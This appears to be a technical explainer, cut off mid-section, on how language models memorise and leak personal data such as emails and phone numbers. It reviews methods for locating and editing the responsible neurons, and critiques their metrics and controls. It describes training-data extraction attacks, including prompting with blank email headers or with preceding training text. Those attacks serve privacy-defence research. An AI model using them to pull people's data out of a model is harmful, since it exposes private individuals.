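# Locating and editing the neurons behind memorised personal data in language models

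## How language models come to repeat personal data, and what a neuron is

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from very large collections of documents, which contain personal data, meaning names, email addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and anything else that identifies a person. Research papers usually call this "personally identifiable information", or PII. A trained model sometimes reproduces this data character for character. Some defences try to trace that output to particular parts of the network and then switch those parts off or rewrite them, without retraining the model.

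In an invented example, a model's training text contains the line "For the survey, write to Ilse Varkonda at kestrel83@brackmoor.example", and someone later gives the model everything up to the word "at". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, appends the token with the highest score, and repeats the step on the longer text. This is called greedy decoding; a model can also draw at random from the more likely tokens. If the model produces kestrel83@brackmoor.example, it has leaked the address, which almost certainly came from the training text because nothing in the name suggests "kestrel83". The source would be less clear if the address were ilse.varkonda@brackmoor.example, because a model trained without that line might still produce the address from the name, the company and the usual form of office addresses.

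### Memorised or guessed

Text is memorised when a model can reproduce it because it was in the training data, not because the prompt made it guessable. Extraction means getting memorised text out of the model by prompting or sampling.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguish memorising an email address from associating it with its owner. They say a model has memorised an address if some passage from the training data leads greedy decoding to produce it. The model can associate the address with its owner if a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name, also leads to it. They tested 3,238 pairs of names and addresses on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. When prompted with the 200 tokens that came before each address in the training data, the largest model gave 285 addresses correctly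 (8.8%), but only 42 of those departed from a standard pattern. The prompt "the email address of [name] is" produced one correct address, and a template that imitated the header of a quoted email produced 1.2% of them. An attacker therefore gets very little from these models with only a name, and a good deal more with text that resembles the original document.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed up that last number across 32 languages. The study scored each prompt from 0 to 1 by how much of the target it already contained. With a multilingual model of 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), prompts that drew out an email address had an average overlap of 0.90 with it, against 0.50 for prompts that failed. Prompts with an overlap below 0.5 almost never succeeded. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed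 a prompt that contained a near-identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits. Luo and colleagues add that earlier work on editing models for privacy assumed that leaked items were memorised. This is a real problem for neuron editing, because neurons that help to build firstname.lastname addresses serve an ordinary skill, and switching them off doesn't delete anyone's record.

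Still, some of the leakage is hard to explain as guessing. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were all empty. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that occur in the training data. Makhlouf and colleagues grant that some of these may follow a common pattern, but an empty header contains no name from which the model could guess an address. Raw counts can still be very misleading. In the same experiments, a smaller model given another set of prompts wrote 1,632 different strings in the form of an email address per run, of which 27 were real.

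### Repetition, model size and fine-tuning

An address in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one. This repetition is the clearest cause of memorisation. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 (about one in four) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate changed little between 1 and 13 occurrences, then rose steeply.

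Larger models also leak more. In Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but share their training data, the blank header drew 6 real addresses per run from the 160-million-parameter model, 88 from the 410-million model and 263 from the 1.4-billion model. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens that preceded each of 483 hand-checked items and counted only exact completions. The 160-million model completed 2.7% of the items and a 6.9-billion model completed 13.6%. The larger model returned almost 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.

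These results fit an earlier finding about training text in general. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size, the number of duplicates and the length of the prompt, so doubling any one of these adds roughly the same amount of memorisation each time. In other model families, they found a similar effect of size, but the effect of duplication was less consistent.

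All of this concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Many organisations then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection of their own, such as patient letters or legal files, which it can also memorise. Repetition predicts memorisation less well in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variance in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text, and whether the name is useful for the task, matter more than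 frequency.

### Pretrained and planted memories

In most experiments on neuron editing, researchers fine-tune a model on text full of personal data and then try to remove that data from the model. This is convenient because they know exactly what the fine-tuning text contained and can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, for instance, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) count a record as leaked only if the fine-tuned model ranks the true name first among several candidates and the original model does not.

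A planted memory may be unrepresentative, though. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced neuron editing as a privacy defence, trained BERT on the same emails 20 times. (BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks in a text.) An edit that removes something the model was just trained on 20 times could fail on an address that another model memorised during pretraining, among billions of unrelated tokens.

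The Enron corpus, one of two collections that recur in these experiments, holds more than 500,000 emails from 158 users at the American energy company. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published them during its investigation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that the messages include social security numbers and credit card numbers. A processed copy also went into the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia. Those models therefore memorise Enron data during pretraining, whereas in BERT it has to be planted by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Pile model on Enron leaves both pretrained and planted memories in the same weights.

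The other collection consists of cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), whose judgments describe the facts of each complaint, including names, dates and places. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 5,000 of these records. They then masked a name in each of 301 records and had the model rank 50 candidates for the gap. It ranked the true name first in 48.5% of the records, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

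### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each input token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. By the last layer, the vector at the word "at" must contain the information the model needs to score possible next tokens.

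Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so it can bring what the model has computed at "Ilse Varkonda" over to "at". The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. If x is the vector that enters, the layer adds (leaving out constant terms)

FF(x) = FF2·σ(FF1·x)

Here FF1 and FF2 are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. FF1 turns x into a longer list, σ acts on each entry of that list, and FF2 brings the result back to the original length. In BERT's base version x has 768 entries and the longer list has 3,072. Write aᵢ for entry i of σ(FF1·x) and vᵢ for column i of FF2, and the formula becomes a sum:

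FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each term belongs to one neuron. The neuron has an activation aᵢ, which changes with the input, and an output vector vᵢ, which stays fixed after training. BERT's base version has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the state into token scores. It holds one vector uₜ for every token t, and the score of t is the dot product of uₜ with the state. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron directly contributes aᵢ(uₜ·vᵢ) to the score of t, ignoring a rescaling step before the unembedding. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 and its output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the vector for "kestrel", it adds 1.2 to that token's score. This multiplies the token's odds by about 3.3 relative to any token whose score the neuron does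 not change. Setting the activation to zero removes that advantage. The neuron can also act indirectly by changing what later layers compute, and this indirect effect is much harder to work out from the weights.

Ablation means setting an activation to zero, or to its average, and observing what changes. Zeroing an activation on every input has the same effect as filling the column vᵢ with zeros, because the product aᵢvᵢ is zero either way. The edit can therefore be made directly in the stored weights, and it adds no computation when the model runs. Shaaban and Elmahallawy apply the same method to the matrix through which attention writes its output, and also count the inputs to that matrix as neurons. A report that a method prunes 1% of neurons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which units were counted.

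### From key-value memories to knowledge neurons

The sum above resembles a lookup table, so Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called row i of FF1 a key and column i of FF2 a value. The layer compares x with each key and adds more of the corresponding value when the match is closer. To test this interpretation, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and had graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. Geva and colleagues then applied the unembedding to the values to see which token each value favoured. In the upper layers, that token matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating passage up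 to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected for a random token. Most neurons, however, do not show this link.

Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in every layer. In at least 68% of the cases they examined, the token that a layer as a whole promoted most was not the one promoted most by any single neuron in it. This evidence is mostly against the model having one neuron whose key matches "write to Ilse Varkonda at" and whose value promotes "kestrel", which would make the record easy to delete.

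Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind single facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They gave each neuron in BERT an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much it contributes to the correct answer, and kept those that scored high across several wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, while zeroing neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by 1.5%. They also tried to replace facts by changing these neurons' output vectors. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, and never did when they made the same change to randomly chosen neurons.

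With privacy already in mind, the researchers chose four relations that often express sensitive information and, for each, zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that turned up most often. For place of birth, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) roughly doubled on the erased relation and rose by 1% on the others. For place of work, it rose by 10% on the others. These results started a line of research, but they fall well short of deleting a person's record, because the edit weakens a relation for everybody at once. A 29% drop in probability can also leave the model's answer unchanged, since a token with a probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.64 and is still chosen under greedy decoding.

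### Find, locate, edit, test

Wu and colleagues extended the idea from facts to personal data and called the units they found privacy neurons. Most later methods follow the same outline. Researchers first find a leak, for example by getting the model to output kestrel83@brackmoor.example. They then do localisation, ranking the model's neurons by how much they contribute to that output across all the tokens of the address, which is rarely a single token. Next, they set the top-ranked activations to zero or change the weights behind them. Finally, they test whether the address still appears and how well the model handles ordinary text. A careful test also makes the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control, because almost any damage to a network will disturb a string it has memorised.

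Ideally, the model would never learn the address. Data scrubbing removes personal data from the training text, and differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any one record. Neither can fix a model already in use, and Wu and colleagues observe that leaks often surface only after training has finished. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and a filter that blocks certain keywords in the output leaves the memorised data in the weights. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, editing took less than 5% of the time they had spent fine-tuning BERT. Those edits covered small batches, such as 20 phone numbers, which took less than one hour. Editing 1,000 phone numbers took 17.6 hours.

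## Measuring leakage and damage

An edit should make a model less likely to reveal certain data without changing its other behaviour. Testers have several scores for each of these goals, and the same edit can look thorough on one score and superficial on another.

### Exposure

*The Secret Sharer* introduced exposure, which suits secrets with a fixed format. Suppose a training text contains "Call Ilse Varkonda on" followed by ten digits. The tester lists every number that could fill the gap, has the model assign each a probability, and sorts them with the most probable first. If R is the set of possible secrets and rank(s) is the position of the true one, then

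exposure(s) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(s)

Exposure reaches its maximum, log₂|R|, when the true number comes first, and is zero when it comes last. It rises by one bit each time the rank halves. A number the model has not memorised will typically land in the middle of the list, with an exposure of 1.

There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is 33.2. Wu and colleagues report that their edit lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers in BERT from 15.74 to 9.78. If all 10¹⁰ numbers were possible, an exposure of 15.74 corresponds to rank 2^(33.22 − 15.74), or about 183,000, and 9.78 to about 11.4 million. The edit therefore moved a number with average exposure some 60 times further down the list. But even before the edit, an attacker working through the list in order would have needed about 183,000 guesses to reach that number.

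These ranks depend on how many numbers Wu and colleagues ranked, which the paper does not state. If they fixed the area code, 10⁷ numbers remain, and the same two exposures correspond to ranks of about 183 and 11,400. The set is very unlikely to have been much smaller, because phone numbers that occurred at least ten times in the training data had an average exposure of 23.15 before the edit, and the maximum for 10⁷ numbers is 23.25. This assumes an exact ranking. *The Secret Sharer* also describes an estimate that extrapolates from a sample of candidates and has no upper limit. The figure of 23.15 also shows that a mean of 15.74 can include some numbers that the model ranks very high.

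In *The Secret Sharer*, with about 2³⁰ possible secrets, extraction never worked below an exposure of 31 and always worked above 33. Among the social security numbers in the Enron emails, the researchers extracted one with an exposure of 32 and none of the five with exposures between 10 and 22. Those networks were much smaller than BERT, but an exposure of 15.74 still looks far too low for extraction when all ten digits are unknown.

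Real phone numbers are also not random. Wu and colleagues' example starts with 713, an area code for Houston, where Enron had its headquarters. A model that had learned only to rank 713 numbers first, in no particular order, would give a typical 713 number an exposure of about 11 on the ten-digit scale. The area code alone may therefore account for a good part of the original 15.74.

Exposure can reveal memorised data that simply prompting the model may miss. In one test, a planted nine-digit number beginning with 2 ranked first among all 10⁹ possibilities, although the model's most likely first digit was 0. Greedy decoding would have started with 0 and missed the number, but a search over complete numbers found it.

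### Scores for tokens and passages

There is no fixed list of possible names, so Wu and colleagues score these by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For a name made up of tokens e₁ to eₘ and a prompt Q,

MRR = (1/m) Σ 1/rank(eᵢ | Q)

If the two tokens of a name rank first and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The maximum is 1, when every token ranks first. Yet the paper reports an MRR of 1.21 before the edit and 1.15 after it, which this formula cannot produce. It also counts a name as memorised if its MRR is below 1.5, a condition every name meets under this formula. The results for names are therefore very hard to interpret. Even a correctly computed MRR has a weakness, because moving a token from first place to second lowers its contribution by 0.5, about as much as moving it from second place to the bottom of the vocabulary.

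For longer passages, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used two scores. (Their own defence trains the model in reverse, so that the target text becomes less likely.) Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model would choose first if it had all the true tokens before them:

MA(x) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ 1[argmax p(· | x₍<t₎) = xₜ]

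Here x is a passage of T tokens, x₍<t₎ is everything before token t, and the bracket equals 1 if the model's top choice is correct and 0 otherwise. The tester supplies the true tokens at every step, so the model's mistakes don't affect its later predictions. It can miss "kestrel" and still score on the rest of the address. Predictable words such as "the" also count as much as the secret.

Extraction likelihood comes closer to an attack. The tester cuts the passage at each position t in turn and lets the model f continue by itself:

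ELₙ(x) = (1/(T − n)) Σₜ overlapₙ(f(x₍<t₎), x₍≥t₎)

The overlap is the share of n-token sequences in the model's output that also occur in the true remainder of the text. The score averages this overlap over weak attacks, which prompt the model with only a few words of the text, and strong ones, which prompt it with almost all of it. But the score can miss short secrets. If n is 10 and an address has eight tokens, the model can print the entire address and score zero because the words around it differ.

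The two scores can differ widely. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied both to personal data in the European court cases. Before any edit, a small GPT-Neo model had a memorisation accuracy of 31.9% and an extraction likelihood of 1.4%. The paper does not give the n used for extraction likelihood, so that figure is hard to compare with other results.

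Both scores are usually above zero, even on text the model has never seen. Jang and colleagues therefore call a passage forgotten once both scores are no higher than the average for unseen text. This baseline is sensible, but it doesn't replace a random control, because it shows only that the passage now scores like unseen text on these two measures.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, look beyond the model's first choice, since an attacker who samples many times will sometimes get the second or the twentieth. If r is the rank of a token t, their capped rank score is

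Score@k(t) = r/k if r < k, and 1 otherwise

A higher score means less leakage. With k = 100, a token at rank 30 scores 0.3, and any token outside the top 100 scores 1. A whole address gets the higher score of its two rarest tokens, on the grounds that an attacker needs every token. This is reasonable if the attacker has no prior knowledge. But an address can score 1 because a single token is outside the top 100, even if all the others remain the model's first choice, and an attacker who can guess that token from the owner's name may get the rest. Rank also doesn't show probability, since a token in second place might have a probability of 40% or 0.1%.

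### Counting extracted items and choosing from a list

An attacker may not have a particular person in mind. In that case the tester samples a lot of text, collects everything that looks like personal data, and compares it with the training data. If C is the set of personal items in the training data and E is the set extracted, then, as in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023),

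recall = |C ∩ E| / |C|

precision = |C ∩ E| / |E|

The small model that wrote 1,632 address-like strings, 27 of them real, had a precision of 1.7%. Precision matters to an attacker who can't check which strings are real. Recall can only rise as more samples are drawn, so a comparison before and after an edit needs the same number of samples. A string that the model put together by chance also counts as a hit in both precision and recall if it matches a real item.

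Inference accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ranks the true item first in a list of candidates. Shaaban and Elmahallawy measured 48.5% for names in court records, with 50 candidates for each name. The test is sensitive, but it is also easy for the attacker. Ranking first among 50 corresponds to at most 5.6 bits of exposure, compared with 33.2 for a ten-digit phone number, and the attacker needs a list that already contains the answer. The result also depends on the other candidates. If a record describes a Turkish applicant and only three names on the list are Turkish, the model can score well without having memorised any of them. Shaaban and Elmahallawy partly corrected for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

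### Recalled or inferred from the prompt

Most of these scores give the same credit for a remembered address and a well-guessed one. Luo and colleagues used their overlap score to separate the two. For a true item s and a prompt p, it is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that occurs in both, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, Luo and colleagues score the part before the @ and the domain separately, leave out the final suffix, and average the two scores weighted by length. For the invented prompt "For the survey, write to Ilse Varkonda at", the address ilse.varkonda@brackmoor.example has an overlap of 0.67 and kestrel83@brackmoor.example has 0.22. They then calculate the hit rate only for prompts below a chosen overlap, such as 0.5.

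One study tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so that the researchers could check what was in the training data. They took about 48,750 cases from mC4 in which a name appeared with an email address and a phone number. Given the 100 tokens before each address or phone number, the largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers, nearly all of them after prompts with a high overlap.

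They also asked for email addresses by name, with prompts such as "The email of [name] is", some of which included the person's phone number. Only 0.06% of these prompts produced the right address. Of the 172 correct answers, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the owner's name. The model had also produced just three of the 172 when given the original text. If it had stored these addresses, it should have produced many more of them from that text.

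The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 further cases whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model produced the correct address about as often for these as for the ones it had trained on, even though it could not have memorised them. The probability the model gave to the correct answer followed the same pattern, so a score that uses probabilities does not avoid the problem.

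Genuine recall of personal data may not be as rare as Luo and colleagues conclude, because their overlap score can exclude real memories. If the prompt above also mentioned the company Brackmoor, the overlap for kestrel83@brackmoor.example would rise to 0.61. Any count limited to prompts below 0.5 would then exclude the address, even though nothing in the prompt suggests "kestrel83". They also studied only pretraining, whereas most editing experiments plant the data by fine-tuning.

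The result may also depend on the model and the data. In a repeat of the first test with GPT-J on the Enron emails, successful prompts had an average overlap of 0.77 and failed ones 0.55, a much narrower gap than in the largest multilingual model. Makhlouf and colleagues extracted hundreds of real addresses from the same GPT-J by prompting it with a blank email header. GPT-J has probably memorised a fair number of Enron addresses, while inference probably explains most of what the multilingual models produced.

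However, the two sets of results agree for prompts that contain only a name. GPT-J produced 28 correct addresses in response to four such prompts. Half of the addresses were at general email providers such as Hotmail, and the part before the @ in these had an average overlap of 0.98 with the prompt.

A leakage rate measured by asking for a named person's email address mostly reflects how well the model guesses. If the rate falls after an edit, the model may have lost stored addresses or only some of its ability to guess them. Chen and colleagues used prompts of this kind for their Enron test, so either explanation could account for their results there. A tester could distinguish the two by running the same prompts for people who were never in the training data. If the hit rate falls just as much for them, the edit has reduced the model's ability to guess.

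A low leakage rate does not prove that a model is safe either. Huang and colleagues found that prompting a model with the text that preceded an address in training can extract far more addresses than prompting it with a name.

### Damage to everything else

The commonest measure of damage is perplexity on text outside the edited set:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎))

A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Because the formula averages over all tokens, perplexity barely rises when an edit seriously harms the model's predictions of only a few of them. Suppose names and addresses make up 2% of the tokens in a set of emails, and an edit halves the probability the model assigns to each of them while leaving the rest unchanged. Perplexity would rise by a factor of 2^0.02, or 1.4%. In the main experiment of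 Wu and colleagues, it rose from 3.07 to 3.11, or 1.3%. Their edit may not have harmed names and addresses in this way, but we can't rule that out from perplexity alone.

Jang and colleagues also doubted that perplexity was a good measure of general ability after unlearning, and relied on nine question-answering and language benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. After the smallest GPT-Neo model had unlearned some passages, its score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose in the best case from 37.6% to 45.6%. Unlearning is not intended to improve a model's reading, so a stable or rising benchmark score is weak evidence that an edit was precise.

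Ashuach and colleagues measured precision directly. Specificity is the share of other memorised items, ones that the edit was supposed to leave alone, that the model still reproduces exactly:

specificity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(Pᵢ) = Sᵢ]

Ashuach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on invented social security numbers and tried to remove half of them. They measured specificity, the share of prompts for the remaining numbers to which the edited model gave the same text as before the edit. After one of the rival methods they tested, specificity was 1.4%, so the model had lost nearly all the numbers it was meant to keep. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 61.05 before the edit and 61.06 after it. Ashuach and colleagues warn that general benchmarks may miss local damage of this sort.

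If a specificity test checks whether the model retains other people's social security numbers, forgetting them makes the edit imprecise but is hardly a loss to anyone. Users would notice damage to the model's handling of ordinary text with names and addresses in it, such as an inability to copy an address from the message it is answering or to keep two people apart in a summary. Multiple-choice exams test very little of this. The general text on which Chen and colleagues measured accuracy excluded personal data, and even there accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.2% after they switched off neurons in the small GPT-Neo model. In one of their examples, a passage about a police investigation, the edited model wrote "the" where the original model had written people's names. They present this as successful protection, and for that record it is, but the same behaviour would be a fault in a summary of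 a document supplied by the user.

Ashuach and colleagues come closer to a suitable test. They show four examples in which their edited model still gives public contact addresses, such as the one for Microsoft's customer support. Four selected examples are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger set would be easy to assemble.

An edit may also affect the privacy of people whose data it did not target. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines how removing some people's data changes what a model leaks about others. It cites earlier work in which unlearning made it easier to tell whether other texts had been in the training data. Testers who score only the deleted items would miss this, so they also need to measure leakage about people whose data stayed in the model.

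## Finding neurons to switch off by gradient attribution and learned masks

Researchers have two main ways of choosing which neurons to switch off. With gradient attribution, they score every neuron for its contribution to a leaked secret and switch off the highest-scoring ones. With a learned mask, they give every neuron a switch and train the switches until the model stops leaking the secret. Both ideas date from 2023 and 2024 and were first tried on models that are small by today's standards. Research has since moved from neurons towards features, which are directions found with a sparse autoencoder, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. Later methods still use many of the same steps and have some of the same problems.

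### Scoring a single neuron

DEPN starts with a passage that leads the model to reveal a secret. On that passage each neuron has a normal activation, b. To score a neuron, DEPN sets its activation to b/20, then 2b/20, and so on up to b. At each of these 20 steps it calculates the gradient of the secret's probability P, meaning how fast P would change if the activation rose slightly. The score is the average gradient multiplied by b:

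score = (b/20) Σⱼ ∂P/∂a, with the gradient taken at a = jb/20 for j = 1 to 20

This method is called integrated gradients, and Wu and colleagues took it from the search for knowledge neurons by Dai and colleagues.

Suppose that P depends on only two neurons:

P = σ(1.5a₁ + 0.2a₂ − 2)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the normal activations are a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, which give P = 0.77. Removing neuron 1 lowers P to 0.14, while removing neuron 2 lowers it to 0.73. The 20-step scores, 0.63 and 0.04, match these drops, apart from a small rounding error, because adding up the slope of a curve over many small steps gives the total change in its height.

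The gradient at the normal activation alone would be a poor guide when the model gives its answer a probability near 1. If a₁ were 6, P would be 0.999 and the curve would be almost flat at that point. Multiplying the gradient by the activation would give a score of 0.007, although removing the neuron would lower P to 0.14. This matters for memorised data because models often give probabilities near 1 to strings that appear many times in their training data.

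For a single neuron, though, the method takes 20 runs to estimate an effect that researchers could measure directly in one, by zeroing the neuron and running the model again. Integrated gradients save time only if many neurons are scaled up together, since one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Shaaban and Elmahallawy scale up all the neurons in an attention or feed-forward block at once. For BERT's 12 feed-forward layers, this would take 240 steps per record, compared with 36,864 runs to zero each neuron separately. The scores in a block then add up to roughly the effect of zeroing the whole block, but an individual score no longer estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

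The two versions give very different results when neurons are redundant. For example, if P = σ(6a₁ + 6a₂ − 3) and both activations are 1, either neuron alone can keep P at 0.95. Scoring them separately therefore gives each only about 0.05, although removing both lowers P from almost 1 to 0.05. Scaling them up together gives each a score of 0.48. Scaling one layer at a time would still miss a backup neuron in another layer.

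A score can also be negative, which means that the neuron makes the secret less likely and switching it off would increase the leak. If we add a neuron with a weight of −1 and an activation of 1 to the first example, P falls to 0.55, and zeroing the new neuron would bring it back to 0.77. DEPN avoids switching off such neurons by choosing only those with the highest scores. LDEDE, a 2026 framework by Zhao Zhengyuan and colleagues, probably makes more use of the sign, since Shaaban and Elmahallawy cite it in connection with "polarity-aware" editing. It finds neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of an output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

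A neuron can score highly without being specific to one secret. Suppose neuron 1 in the first example has an activation of 2 in every passage that leads up to a phone number. It could then score highly for all of them, and zeroing it would make every phone number less likely, including those of shops and hospitals. DEPN uses only passages that leak, so it cannot distinguish this neuron from one that responds to a single person's record.

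### Longer secrets and batches of records

A phone number usually consists of several tokens, so its probability P(Y|X), given the prompt X, is a product of token probabilities. By the product rule, its gradient is

∂P(Y|X)/∂a = P(Y|X) · Σᵢ (1/P(yᵢ|X)) · ∂P(yᵢ|X)/∂a

Wu and colleagues' formula for DEPN omits the factor P(Y|X), leaving the gradient of log P(Y|X). DEPN therefore estimates how much a neuron adds to the secret's log-probability rather than its probability. In the first example, the scores become 1.69 and 0.05. The omission can change the ranking of neurons because the missing factor has a different value at each of the 20 steps.

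Using a logarithmic scale is probably still an improvement. If a model gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.5, the whole number has a probability of about 0.001, so every neuron's effect on that probability looks tiny. On a logarithmic scale, halving the probability always counts the same, however small it was.

*Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to DEPN by three of the same researchers, uses another formula, which adds up the gradients of the separate token probabilities. This can rank neurons in the wrong order. Suppose the two tokens of a secret have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02. Removing neuron A would halve the first, and removing neuron B would cut the second to 0.001. The probability of the whole secret would fall from 0.018 to 0.009 without A and to 0.0009 without B, so B matters much more. The logarithmic formula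 gives A a score of about 0.7 and B about 3.0, but adding up token probabilities gives A 0.45 and B 0.02.

To protect a batch of records, DEPN scores the neurons for each record separately. It then counts how many records give each neuron a high score, and zeroes the neurons with the highest counts. The follow-up uses explicit thresholds, selecting a neuron if it scores more than 10% of a record's highest score in more than half of the records.

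Voting favours neurons that many records share. If each of 20 phone numbers depended on one neuron of its own and on ten shared ones, the ten shared neurons would get 20 votes each and the others one vote each. The edit would then switch off neurons that help produce phone numbers in general and leave those specific to one person's number. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) extends the approach to several languages, using gradient attribution to find privacy neurons for each. It calls the neurons that all the languages share "privacy-universal". A neuron that contributes to leaks in every language seems more likely to handle a type of data than to handle one person's record.

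### DEPN's results and the random control

In the main test, DEPN zeroed 200 of BERT's neurons, about 0.5%. This lowered the average exposure of the 20 phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78, with almost no rise in perplexity. A BERT model that had not been trained on Enron had an exposure of 1.58, so the edit removed about 42% of the exposure that fine-tuning had added.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model forget 100 randomly chosen passages. Here they measured perplexity on the passages themselves, so a higher figure means less memorisation. Perplexity rose from 2.30 to 3.67, still well below the 10.05 of the model without Enron training.

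Phone numbers that occurred at least ten times in the training data remained the most exposed after the edit. Their average exposure fell from 23.15 to 15.59, which is still above the threshold of 15 that Wu and colleagues use to count a phone number as memorised. The average for numbers that occurred less often fell from 8.90 to 6.89.

DEPN did better on larger models. In a four-layer version of BERT, zeroing 100 neurons lowered exposure from 5.10 to 3.39 and raised perplexity from 4.09 to 4.57. In BERT-large, zeroing 400 neurons lowered exposure from 18.10 to 7.63 and raised perplexity only from 2.93 to 2.98. Those edits covered 1.2% of the small model's neurons and 0.4% of BERT-large's, which may explain some of the difference in damage. DEPN is weaker on large batches of records and against prompts worded differently from the training text.

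To check whether attribution had found the right neurons, Wu and colleagues also zeroed 200 random ones:

| How the 200 neurons were chosen | Exposure after the edit | Perplexity after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.54 | 3.07 |
| Random | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| Dai and colleagues' attribution, for one token at a time | 10.75 | 3.10 |
| DEPN's attribution, for the whole secret | 9.78 | 3.11 |

Zeroing DEPN's neurons lowered exposure by 5.76 bits. Zeroing random neurons, which involves no localisation, lowered it by 3.06 bits, a little over half as much. The starting exposure is 15.54 in this comparison and 15.74 in the main results, for what seem to be the same numbers.

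The gap is wider when measured in guesses. The fall of 3.06 bits from switching off random neurons moves a phone number about 8 times further down the model's list, while DEPN's fall of 5.76 bits moves it about 54 times further down. DEPN's neurons were therefore between six and seven times as effective as random ones by this measure. Attribution clearly helped, but much less than the main result suggests without the control. Scoring the whole secret helped only a little, since the older method for single tokens came within one bit of DEPN.

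It isn't very surprising that random edits work, because the true numbers were typically far down the model's list even before the edit. A rank that low probably depends on many small differences in probability, which almost any disturbance can change. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that a fall in log-probability does not by itself show that an edit hit its target.

The control could be stricter, too. Both edits changed the same number of neurons, but the random one did no measurable damage, so it could have included more neurons before perplexity reached 3.11. Wu and colleagues do not report how far exposure would have fallen by then. They also give only one figure for random neurons and do not show how much it varies between random choices. The located neurons lie mostly in BERT's top layers, and random neurons from those layers might have done better than random neurons from anywhere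 in the model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy control for this by choosing as many random neurons in each layer as their method prunes there.

### The privacy seesaw

An edit can also make other people's data easier to extract, which Wu, Dong and colleagues call the privacy seesaw. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, on the Enron emails for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). Of the 27,450 phone number entries in the emails, they counted the 93 with an exposure above 15 as memorised. They assumed that a developer would discover only the 22 with an exposure above 20, and ran DEPN on those.

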